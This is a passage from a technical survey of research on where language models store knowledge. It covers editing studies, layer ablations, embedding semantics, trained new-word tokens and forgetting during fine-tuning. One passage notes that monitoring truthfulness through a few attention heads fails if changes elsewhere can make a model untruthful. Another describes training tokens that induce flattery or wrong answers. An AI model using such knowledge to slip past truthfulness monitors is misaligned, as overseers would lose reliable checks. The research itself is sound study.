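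### How an edit can work in the wrong place

The running vector is the sum of what all the layers have added, so a large enough addition from one layer can outweigh the others. Suppose layers 8, 9 and 10 each add one unit in favour of Seattle when the model reads "Space Needle". An editor changes layer 15 so that it adds five units in favour of Paris. The sum now favours Paris by five units to three, although the three layers that store Seattle have not changed.

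An edit to an earlier layer can also work by changing the vector that later layers read. If the editor changes layer 4, the vector that layers 8 to 10 read may no longer match their keys for the Space Needle, and those layers then stop adding anything that makes "Seattle" more likely.

Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. They leave this question to later work.

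If they are right, an edit can override a fact without erasing it. The same could happen in fine-tuning. The layers that changed most would then show where training added the new answer, but the old one might remain intact elsewhere.

### The best edit at a random location

Hase and colleagues used existing editing methods, which may not find the best possible edit at a given location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit directly. They studied a behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

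Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head's output to separate truthful answers from false ones. They made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Wang and Veitch tried the same kind of edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked much less well. The model therefore seemed to encode truthfulness in the heads selected with the probes.

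But the fixed vectors came from the same activations as the probes. If a head's activations barely differ between true and false answers, the head gets a poor probe and probably a poor vector. So the random heads could have failed because the edits were bad.

To find better edits, Wang and Veitch turned the search into a form of fine-tuning. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, with truthful and false answers to each. For a question $x$ with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, the training makes this quantity as small as possible:

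$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ is the edited model's. The first logarithm measures how much the edit has raised the probability of the truthful answer, and the second measures the same for the false answer. Training moves the gap between them toward a fixed value, set by $\tau$, to avoid changing the model more than necessary.

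They confined the edit to chosen heads with a LoRA addition of rank one. If $o$ is the list of all head outputs in a layer and $W$ the matrix that maps them into the residual stream, the edited attention layer adds

$$Wo + (a \cdot o)\,Wb$$

where training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$. Each head has its own block of numbers in $b$. Wang and Veitch kept every block at zero except those of the chosen heads, so the edit could add only what these heads were able to write. The edit's strength, $a \cdot o$, could apparently still depend on the other heads in the layer, so the edit was not completely local.

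They first trained with all the heads available, as a baseline. Other models, fine-tuned as judges, rated the resulting answers far more truthful than before and still informative. Editing only the 16 heads that the probes had picked worked about as well, which on its own would look like excellent evidence that the probes had found the right location. However, the best edits to the same random sets of 16 heads that had seemed useless with the fixed vectors often worked just as well.

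Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the model trained with all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample was representative, editing any one of about 200 of the model's heads would work as well.

The other 19 heads fell short, so location makes some difference. The heads picked using probes also kept a small advantage when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model wrote. Truthfulness may be a special case, because Alpaca could probably already recognise many of the right answers. The edits may only have redirected that ability, which could be easier to do from many places than storing a new fact.

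A successful edit shows, by definition, that a change at that location can alter the behaviour. Wang and Veitch contrast this with the much stronger claim that the location is necessary for the behaviour. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads requires the stronger claim to be true, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without affecting those heads.

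### Editing grammar with the same tools

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used tools for locating facts to study grammar, such as the rule that English requires "those horses" rather than "that horses". With Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons, they found one neuron in BERT for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these". The plural neuron turned up for every noun they tested with "these" or "those". By the measures researchers use for facts, grammatical number was just as localised.

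Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search. It also made "scattered" less probable, which is not grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is correct) but usually comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to respond at least partly to which words tend to occur together. Suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms.

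Niu and colleagues then tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Over 96% of the edits changed the statement they targeted, but far fewer carried over to a synonym or to the same relation stated in reverse. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. After another edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

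From this, Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The toothache example is good evidence that ROME writes isolated associations, but weaker evidence about what the layers stored before the edit, because the original model recommended a dentist under both wordings and the edit may have missed some of the weights responsible. Whether a pattern that works under both wordings counts as knowledge depends on the definition.

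### What causal tracing may still get right

Hase and colleagues themselves argue that causal tracing could be correct about normal recall even though it fails to predict where edits work. Tracing concerns which activations carry a fact while an unedited model recalls it, which is a different question from where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME also works best.

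But this defence weakens the case for storage in the weights. Meng and colleagues had relied on ROME's success to extend their claim from activations to weights. If a successful edit is evidence about a different question, it can't support that step. The remaining evidence comes from experiments that disable the feed-forward layers during recall, such as those in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues set the layers' outputs to zero. Niu and colleagues also question the account of recall itself, because they found that many individual facts did not show the division between middle feed-forward layers and late attention that Meng and colleagues found on average.

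### Training without feed-forward layers

A more drastic test is to remove the suspected store before training and see what the model can't do without it. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers without feed-forward layers. Their main attention-only model had 20 layers and 24 million parameters.

Removing feed-forward layers also makes a model smaller and reduces the compute needed to train it, so comparing the attention-only model with just one standard transformer would be misleading. The researchers trained three kinds of standard transformer, each matched to the attention-only model in one respect. They measured the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of unseen text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

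| Standard model matched on | Layers | Parameters | How much lower its loss was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |
| Computation in training | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.0055 |

A difference of 0.470 means that the standard model typically gave the right token about 1.6 times as much probability, while a difference of 0.0055 means it gave about half a percent more. The smaller difference was almost the same in a second pair of training runs, but in a third pair the standard model became unstable near the end and finished behind. Most of the harm from deleting feed-forward layers therefore came from having fewer parameters, and adding attention layers to restore the parameter count removed nearly all of it.

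The training texts consisted of a question, some reasoning and an answer. In a separate, shorter pair of training runs with equal numbers of parameters, the attention-only model trailed the standard model most on the words of the question, where the preceding text offers few clues and the model has to rely on its weights. After the longest training, the attention-only model scored 74.2% on a science test that supplies a passage containing the answer, while the standard model scored 66.1%.

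This fits the view that feed-forward layers are good at storage, but one result doesn't. Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted that the gap would be largest on memorised answers, but in the longest runs the attention-only model did slightly better on those. They changed their account to emphasise words with little context. Using the revised account, they predicted a loss difference of 0.02 to 0.05 on ordinary educational web pages and measured 0.040.

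They also looked for where the storage had gone, using a measure called stable rank:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2}$$

A matrix's stable rank is the sum of the squares of its entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. It is 1 if the matrix writes along a single direction, and it grows as the matrix spreads its effect over more directions. In standard models, the stable rank of the second feed-forward matrix kept rising through most of training. In attention-only models, this happened instead in the matrix that writes the attention output into the residual stream.

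Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret this as storage moving into attention. Their evidence is indirect because they did not trace individual facts, and their largest model had 87 million parameters. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a transformer can store knowledge without feed-forward layers. We can infer little from it about where a model with both kinds of layer will store its facts. To test that, a researcher has to disable the suspected layers in the trained model itself.

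### Choosing the location in advance

Another way to get firmer evidence is to decide where a concept will go before training. Sparse concept anchoring does this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the activations for a few labelled examples towards a chosen direction. Its developers tried it on a small network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. They assigned red to the first number and labelled fewer than one in a thousand training examples.

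When the researchers removed the red direction from the activations, the network could no longer reconstruct red. It reconstructed orange somewhat less well, while lime and purple were unaffected. But when they permanently set the weights for the number that encoded red to zero, the network also got worse at reconstructing cyan, because it had been using that number for other colours too. They could delete red cleanly only after adding a second term that pushed other colours away from red's location. Even though they had chosen that location themselves, they had to check separately what else the network stored there.

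The developers later anchored red in a small transformer trained on equations such as "red + blue = purple". At first, the extra term pulled every position in a red equation towards the chosen direction, including the plus sign. They reduced this by letting the term concentrate on the positions already closest to that direction. They did not test whether deleting red would leave the other colours intact. The technique can't show where an existing model stores anything, but a network in which a concept's location is known is useful for testing localisation methods.

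### Damage to related facts

An edit can succeed on its target while damaging many facts that nobody meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities. The entities had places on three separate rings, and each fact stated which entity was one to four steps from another on one of the rings. After training, the model's activations for the entities also formed rings.

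The researchers used ROME to replace a correct answer with an entity further along the ring. They then tested the model on facts about another ring, which the editing method was supposed to preserve. Moving the answer by one step lowered accuracy on those facts by 1.9 percentage points, and moving it by two steps lowered it by 66.7 points.

To measure the effect on the model's representations, they computed the distance between every pair of entities before the edit, $D_0$, and after it, $D_*$:

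$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_0\|_F}{\|D_0\|_F}$$

The score is zero if no distance has changed. It averaged 1.8 for edits of one step and more than 20 for edits of two. In separate edits that corrected the model's mistakes, a higher score went with a larger loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. They found a milder version in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where they used MEMIT to make 36 false changes to the order of the months. The further they moved the months, the more the model's ring of months broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

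### Controls for a claim about location

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the documents about Dunmarrow, the invented city below sea level, then edits layers 10 to 14 so that the model places the city on a hill. They conclude that these layers had stored the city's elevation. Four more tests would show how much to trust that conclusion.

1. Random locations. Search for the best edit of the same size in several randomly chosen groups of layers. If many of these also put Dunmarrow on a hill, the success in layers 10 to 14 is no evidence that they stored its height.
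2. Necessity. Return layers 10 to 14 to their values before fine-tuning and leave the rest of the model alone. If it still gives the right height, it doesn't need the changes in those layers, although they may contain a second copy. Weight grafting, covered in a later section, can test both whether a group of changed weights is necessary and whether it is sufficient.
3. Specificity. Ask about the height of other cities, and about unrelated subjects. If every harbour city is now on a hill, the edit has changed something much broader than one fact about Dunmarrow.
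4. Related facts. Ask what a long power cut would do to the city. If the edited model puts Dunmarrow on a hill but still predicts that the streets will flood when the pumps stop, the edit has missed part of what fine-tuning stored. It is also worth checking facts that should have stayed the same, such as the city's name for its harbour or the order of its districts, because the edit may have damaged them.

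## What token embeddings hold, and what can be taught through them alone

In the experiments described so far, researchers looked for knowledge in the attention and feed-forward layers. But every token also has an input embedding, which training normally adjusts along with the other weights, so part of a concept could be stored there, before the first layer. Researchers have looked for meaning in the embeddings of trained models, and have also trained models whose embeddings can't store meaning. In another experiment, they taught an already trained model a new word by training only that word's embedding.

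### Semantic structure in embedding matrices

Philosophers of language disagree about how much of a word's meaning is fixed and how much comes from context. The most extreme view, which François Recanati calls meaning eliminativism, is that speakers need no store of fixed word meanings. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, point out that a transformer could work this way, with input embeddings serving only as placeholders and later layers supplying all the meaning.

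To check this, they took the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model, and sorted them into 200 groups with k-means clustering, which puts each vector in the group whose average is closest to it. They then read through the groups and set aside 74 that contained only symbols, word fragments or forms of one particular word. Some others shared only a grammatical form, such as the ending "-ing". They listed 67 groups whose members clearly belonged together by meaning, including family members, time zones and words for smells. This is an informal test, because it's easy to find a theme in a list after the fact. Still, if the embeddings were only placeholders, "scent" and "aroma", which share no letters, would be unlikely to end up in the same group.

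Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, made a similar test less subjective by comparing groups with databases of real names and places. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for communities, sets of tokens with more links among themselves than chance would produce. In ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, the communities of names and places had an average precision of 0.76 to 0.81, depending on how many neighbours each token was linked to. They also checked whether numbers were in order. Of the years between 1816 and 2021, 96% were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after. The same was true of 71% of the numbers between 300 and 400.

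Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared embeddings with people's judgements. To find a direction for a scale such as "kind" to "cruel", they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between their embeddings:

$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\|a_j^+ - a_j^-\|}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair $j$. A word's position on the scale is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and $d$. Kozlowski and colleagues computed this for 301 words on 28 scales in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and compared the results with a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales. They resembled the three dimensions that psychologists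 have long found in human ratings, which are roughly good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

They also tested whether the rest of the model uses this structure. They moved a word's embedding along one direction, by 35% of its length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call winter kind. These side effects were proportional to the overlap between the two directions. The later layers therefore respond to the meaning in the embeddings.

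Gemma 3 has tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix is also used to score the next token, so some of the structure may come from that second use. Words that fit the same gap in a sentence need similar output embeddings. But Kozlowski and colleagues found similar, somewhat weaker patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models in those families have separate input and output matrices.

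Input embeddings thus contain a good deal of word meaning, but this is little evidence that they contain facts. Each embedding belongs to a single token, and many names span several tokens, so a name like "Golden Gate Bridge" has no input embedding of its own. In their recall experiments, Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced most of the words associated with a subject to the layers above its input embeddings.

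### Models that never learn their embeddings

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, trained language models whose input embeddings could not acquire meaning because they were frozen throughout training. To make each embedding, Bochkov drew the token's characters side by side in a standard font, resized the picture to 32 by 32 pixels, and turned the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers by a fixed statistical procedure. The resulting vectors grouped tokens mostly by length.

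The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and learned from about 9 billion tokens of text, in English alone or with Russian or Chinese. For comparison, Bochkov trained models with the same architecture and data but ordinary trainable embeddings. In the pair with 0.5 billion parameters, the loss curves were nearly identical. Freezing the embeddings therefore barely affected how well the model predicted text, and the frozen-embedding model could not have predicted text this well without learning a lot about how words are used.

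The comparison with trainable embeddings does not show how much the pictures helped. Related words often look alike, as "walk" and "walked" do, so the pictures gave the model some clues to meaning. Bochkov therefore trained another model with random black-and-white noise in place of each picture. This model still learned, but five to ten times more slowly, so the clues were useful but not necessary. Some of the slowdown may have occurred because the noise vectors were harder to train on for purely numerical reasons.

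Bochkov puts more weight on results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. A model with 0.5 billion parameters and frozen embeddings scored 22.29%, while its counterpart with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. Bochkov argues that ordinary embeddings suffer from interference because the same vector has to identify a token and express its meaning. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so neither model showed any knowledge of the subjects, and the gap may only reflect how often each one gave a usable answer. The loss curves are better evidence, though only for models far smaller than the ones people normally fine-tune.

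The frozen models don't contradict the semantic structure in ordinary embeddings. Training changes any weight that improves the predictions, and it is useful to have similar embeddings for "scent" and "aroma", because what the layers learn about one word then partly applies to the other. When the embeddings are frozen, the first layers can do this job instead. Suppose token $t$ has the fixed vector $e_t$. The first feed-forward layer can match $e_t$ against its keys and add a learned vector $f(e_t)$, so that the running vector becomes

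$$e_t + f(e_t)$$

If the fixed vectors are different enough, training can produce an $f$ that maps "scent" and "aroma" close together. The model then has something very like a learned embedding for each word. It could work this way, but Bochkov's results don't establish that it does. The output embeddings may also have learned some meaning, since Bochkov describes freezing only the input layer.

This doesn't mean that a finished model could do without the meaning in its embeddings. Gemma's layers have learned to use Gemma's embeddings, and would work poorly if pictures replaced them. The same caution applies to the attention-only transformers in the previous section. The next section covers a different experiment, fine-tuning a finished model with its original embeddings frozen.

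### Teaching a model one new word

The reverse experiment freezes the whole model and trains only the embedding of a new token. Researchers have trained input vectors for frozen models since at least 2021, often as a "soft prompt", a set of vectors placed before the text to make the model do a particular task. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes using such a vector as a new word, or neologism, in ordinary sentences. The paper argues that people and models understand the world through different concepts, and need new words for those that only one side has.

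In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

1. Add a new token to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single", and all other weights stay frozen. The token can appear in prompts, but the model can't generate it.
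2. Collect data that show the concept. The researchers took 700 questions and added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap. A stronger language model wrote responses that showed the concept, for example by flattering the user. Responses in Gemma's usual manner served as a contrast. With three samples per question, this gave 2,100 training examples.
3. Train the new embedding to make the model prefer the responses that show the concept.
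4. Use the new word in prompts with questions that were not in the training data.

Step 3 uses a preference loss. For a prompt $x$, let $y^+$ be the response that shows the concept and $y^-$ the ordinary one. Let $r(y)$ measure how much more probable the training has made a response:

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before training. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y^+)\big)$$

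where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term gets smaller as $y^+$ gains on $y^-$. On its own, it could also shrink if both responses became less probable, as long as $y^-$ lost more. The second term discourages this by rewarding a rise in the probability of $y^+$ itself.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven simple concepts on 100 new questions. They scored each new word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

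$$\frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

| Concept | Ordinary answers | Training examples | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by the model's description of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% |
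| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% |

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap. The researchers also taught Gemma five more complex concepts from the AxBench benchmark, such as working islands into an answer on any subject. For four of the five, the new word did about as well as the training examples or better.

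The last column of the table comes from asking the model what its new word meant. For the wrong-answer word, Gemma described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training data included no definitions. To test such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked twelve questions about each word and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into an instruction. Using this instruction in place of the new word closed 83% of the gap on average.

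A description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers called for misspellings and random strings of characters, which goes well beyond getting an answer wrong. Gemma's replies could also display the behaviour while describing it, and Gemini may have picked up the behaviour from that display. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the frequent use of "like".

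When asked for synonyms instead, Gemma gave some strange ones, such as "lack" for the single-sentence word. Requesting "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Evidently both models could already treat "lack" as a request for brevity, though no person would use the word that way.

### Learning from definitions

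Neologism learning relies on examples of the desired behaviour, whereas *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) uses definitions. Sastre and Rosá collected texts explaining a concept and replaced every mention of it with a new token. They trained that token's embedding to make the texts more probable and kept the rest of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct frozen. They expected the embedding to capture what the texts have in common, because a single vector has to help predict many different passages.

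One concept was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá tested it on 306 answers drawn from the writing of schoolchildren learning English, 215 of which contained errors. When the prompt told the model to use the technique named by the new token, it recast 62% of the faulty answers. It recast only 17% when the prompt used the word "recasting", but 94% when the prompt also included the full definitions. The model could therefore recast before any training, but the ordinary word was a poor cue. With the definitions, it also recast 82% of the answers that had no errors, compared with 41% with the token.

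Another token stood for hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that models sometimes give. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, telling the model not to generate them reduced false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%. However, correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often without getting better at recognizing which of its answers were right.

To see whether a vector could also hold facts, Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, an invented landmark in Montevideo. They wrote ten prompts asking for facts, summaries, jokes and analogies.

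With the Eiffel Tower token, the model answered factual questions correctly and used the concept in jokes and analogies. Llama's weights already contained the facts, so the vector only had to trigger their recall. With the Austral Tower token, the model wrote about a large, culturally important tower associated with Montevideo, and could use it in creative tasks. But it often made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. In a prompt meant to bring out the tower's location, Buenos Aires and Montevideo were both strong candidates for the next word. Ten prompts are too few to measure how often such errors happen, but in these the model got right what it could assemble from existing concepts such as "tower" and "Montevideo", and was unreliable on details that only the article could have supplied.

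### What success with one vector implies

When training can change only one vector $v$, the model's output is $F(v, \text{text})$, where $F$ stands for all the frozen weights. Training searches for a $v$ that makes $F$ produce the desired behaviour. If it succeeds, the frozen layers could already produce that behaviour when given the right input, which suggests that training redirected the model rather than storing something new. The same reasoning applies to steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. Some LoRA runs do little more than add a steering vector, as a later section explains.

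Comparing a learned word with a plain instruction is a useful check on this. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B Instruct words for two behaviours that required no new knowledge: answering in under 50 words and answering in a way suited to young children. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and an ordinary instruction closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%.

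Park and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters with 3.4 million weights instead of the new word's 4,096, and these did worse on both concepts. This is weak evidence that one vector is better than LoRA, because they did not tune the LoRA settings and the model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. It does show that more trainable weights do not guarantee a larger change in behaviour.

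The inference is less obvious for a concept that has no ordinary name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with this word, but only 28% of the time when the prompt gave five examples instead. Gemma probably didn't already have this exact concept. But they also trained a word for short answers, which succeeded 72% of the time on the same measure, so much of the new concept may have been brevity, which Gemma already had. The concept can't have been only brevity, because Gemma rarely gave short answers when the prompt asked for probable answers with many numbers in them. A vector can combine existing abilities in a way that no existing word does, and whether that combination counts as a new concept is partly a matter of definition.

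A stronger objection is that the vector itself can store information. In Llama 3.1 8B it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this space a frozen model can use. They placed one trainable vector before a text and trained it until the model could predict nearly every token that followed. A single vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model can't have known the random sequences beforehand, so the vector must have supplied them.

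This shows that a vector's content can be new even when the model already had the ability to use it. It doesn't refute the argument about $F$, since the frozen layers must already be able to turn such a vector into text. How much text they can recover depends heavily on the number of layers. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first few layers, trained it briefly to repair the damage, and measured how many tokens it could recover from one vector. The average was 97 with one layer and 400 with four, compared with 1,438 for the full model.

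Reproducing a text is also different from using it. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors to make a model reproduce the opening text of multiple-choice questions, then put each vector in front of the text it encoded. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell from 61.9% to about 41%. When they stopped the first several layers from attending to the vector, accuracy recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. They conclude that a vector can make the model reproduce a text perfectly through "brittle steering" without encoding meaning that the model can use elsewhere. Because the original text stayed in the prompt, the test shows that the vector disrupts the model's normal processing, but not whether the model could answer questions from the vector alone.

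Sastre and Rosá point out that a vector of this kind is a special case of a concept token, one trained on a single text that starts with the token. The Austral Tower vector had to help predict many passages at once. Details such as a height or a date affect only a few tokens in a 35-page article, so encoding them does little to reduce the training loss. Lack of space is probably not why the model got such details wrong, since a height and a date would take up only a few dozen bits.

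Details the model could not guess are therefore the best test of whether a vector has stored anything new. Suppose someone trains only the embedding of a new token for Dunmarrow, the invented city below sea level. If the model then describes a damp port where people worry about floods, its existing concepts are enough to explain the description. If it also gives the correct elevation, founding year and district names, the vector must contain them. One would still have to ask about the power cut to find out whether the model can reason from these details.

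## Fine-tuning with the embeddings frozen

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma 3 a new word by training one embedding and freezing everything else. Many fine-tuning runs instead freeze all the embeddings and train the other layers. Whether a run freezes the input embeddings, the output embeddings or both matters a great deal, because ordinary training moves the two kinds very differently.

### How training moves each kind of embedding

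Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. For the input embedding $e_t$ of token $t$, the gradient is a sum over the positions where the token occurs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{i:\,x_i = t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{0,i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $h_{0,i}$ is the starting value of the running vector there. If the token never occurs, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. Fine-tuning on Korean text therefore produces no gradient for the input embedding of the English word "bridge".

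Output embeddings are different because the model scores its whole vocabulary at every position. If $y$ is the correct next token, the gradient for the output embedding $u_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = \big(p(t) - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\big)\,h_L$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t = y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training moves the correct token's output embedding towards $h_L$, which raises its score. It moves every other output embedding away from $h_L$, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. During training on Korean, "bridge" is never the correct answer, so its output embedding only ever gets pushes of this second kind.

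These pushes are tiny, since the model gives "bridge" almost no probability in a Korean sentence. But most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Leaving out weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, Adam changes a weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is about the same $g$ at every step, then $\hat m \approx g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} \approx |g|$, so the size of the step is

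$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

With $|g| = 10^{-7}$ and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the step is 0.91 of the learning rate. A gradient a hundred times larger only raises this to 0.999, so the output embedding of "bridge" can move about as far as weights that the Korean text uses. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts the step to 0.001 of the learning rate for the small gradient and 0.09 for the larger one.

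### Forgetting after training on Korean

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured how much damage this drift does. They trained existing models on 40 million tokens of Korean and defined forgetting as the resulting rise in loss on English text and code. They repeated the training many times on six models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing one group of weights each time. They grouped the weights by part of the model (input embeddings, output embeddings or all other layers) and by the size of $\sqrt{\hat v}$ in a run with nothing frozen.

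Between 74% and 86% of the output embedding weights had a $\sqrt{\hat v}$ below $10^{-6}$. These weights belong mostly to tokens that appeared rarely or never in the Korean text. The table compares the results of freezing them with the results of freezing the same number of weights elsewhere, also chosen for having the smallest $\sqrt{\hat v}$.

| Model | Weights frozen | Forgetting removed: output embeddings | Forgetting removed: input embeddings | Forgetting removed: other layers | Change in Korean learning with output embeddings frozen |
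|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 39 million | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% | +5.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81 million | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% | +2.0% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 48 million | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% | +0.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 177 million | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% | +1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (tied) | 110 million | 51.0% | – | 12.3% | +4.4% |

Freezing the output embeddings removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without harming what the models learned. Freezing the input embeddings made almost no difference, as expected from the gradients. In the untied models, 35% to 51% of the numbers in the input embeddings never received a gradient, so they wouldn't have changed even without freezing.

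The sixth model, Pythia with 160 million parameters, broke down at its usual learning rate, and freezing its output embeddings did not help. At a lower learning rate, freezing them reduced forgetting by 68.8%.

The choice of output embeddings to freeze matters. In a separate test on Qwen, freezing a random 56% of them reduced forgetting by 12.1% and learning by 4.5%. Freezing the numbers with the smallest $\sqrt{\hat v}$ reduced forgetting by 42.7% without reducing learning, although that group was also about 40% larger.

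The amount of forgetting depended on the new data. Han and colleagues measured the share of tokens in the old kinds of text that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia 410M, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.043 to 0.080 to 0.657. The jump for Korean is partly due to a higher learning rate, which the researchers say caused about four times the forgetting for almost no extra learning. The share did not predict how much different models would forget on the same data.

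Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone gave similar protection without requiring a list of rare tokens. It removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models of up to 12 billion parameters. Individual runs varied widely, from 4.6% to 46.6% across six runs of Pythia 410M. Most of these results are about loss, but in a related run on mathematical text, a higher $\epsilon$ also preserved more of Pythia 6.9B's ability. Its average score on five standard tests fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with the usual $\epsilon$, but only to 65.4% with the higher one.

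The output embeddings of unused tokens had drifted mostly in one shared direction, but when the researchers subtracted this drift from the finished model, they reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting. They think that other changes made during training had come to compensate for the drift, so removing it alone leaves those changes with nothing to offset. If a model still does badly after its old output embeddings are restored, we therefore can't tell whether it has lost old facts or merely become less likely to state them.

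### Instruction tuning and LoRA

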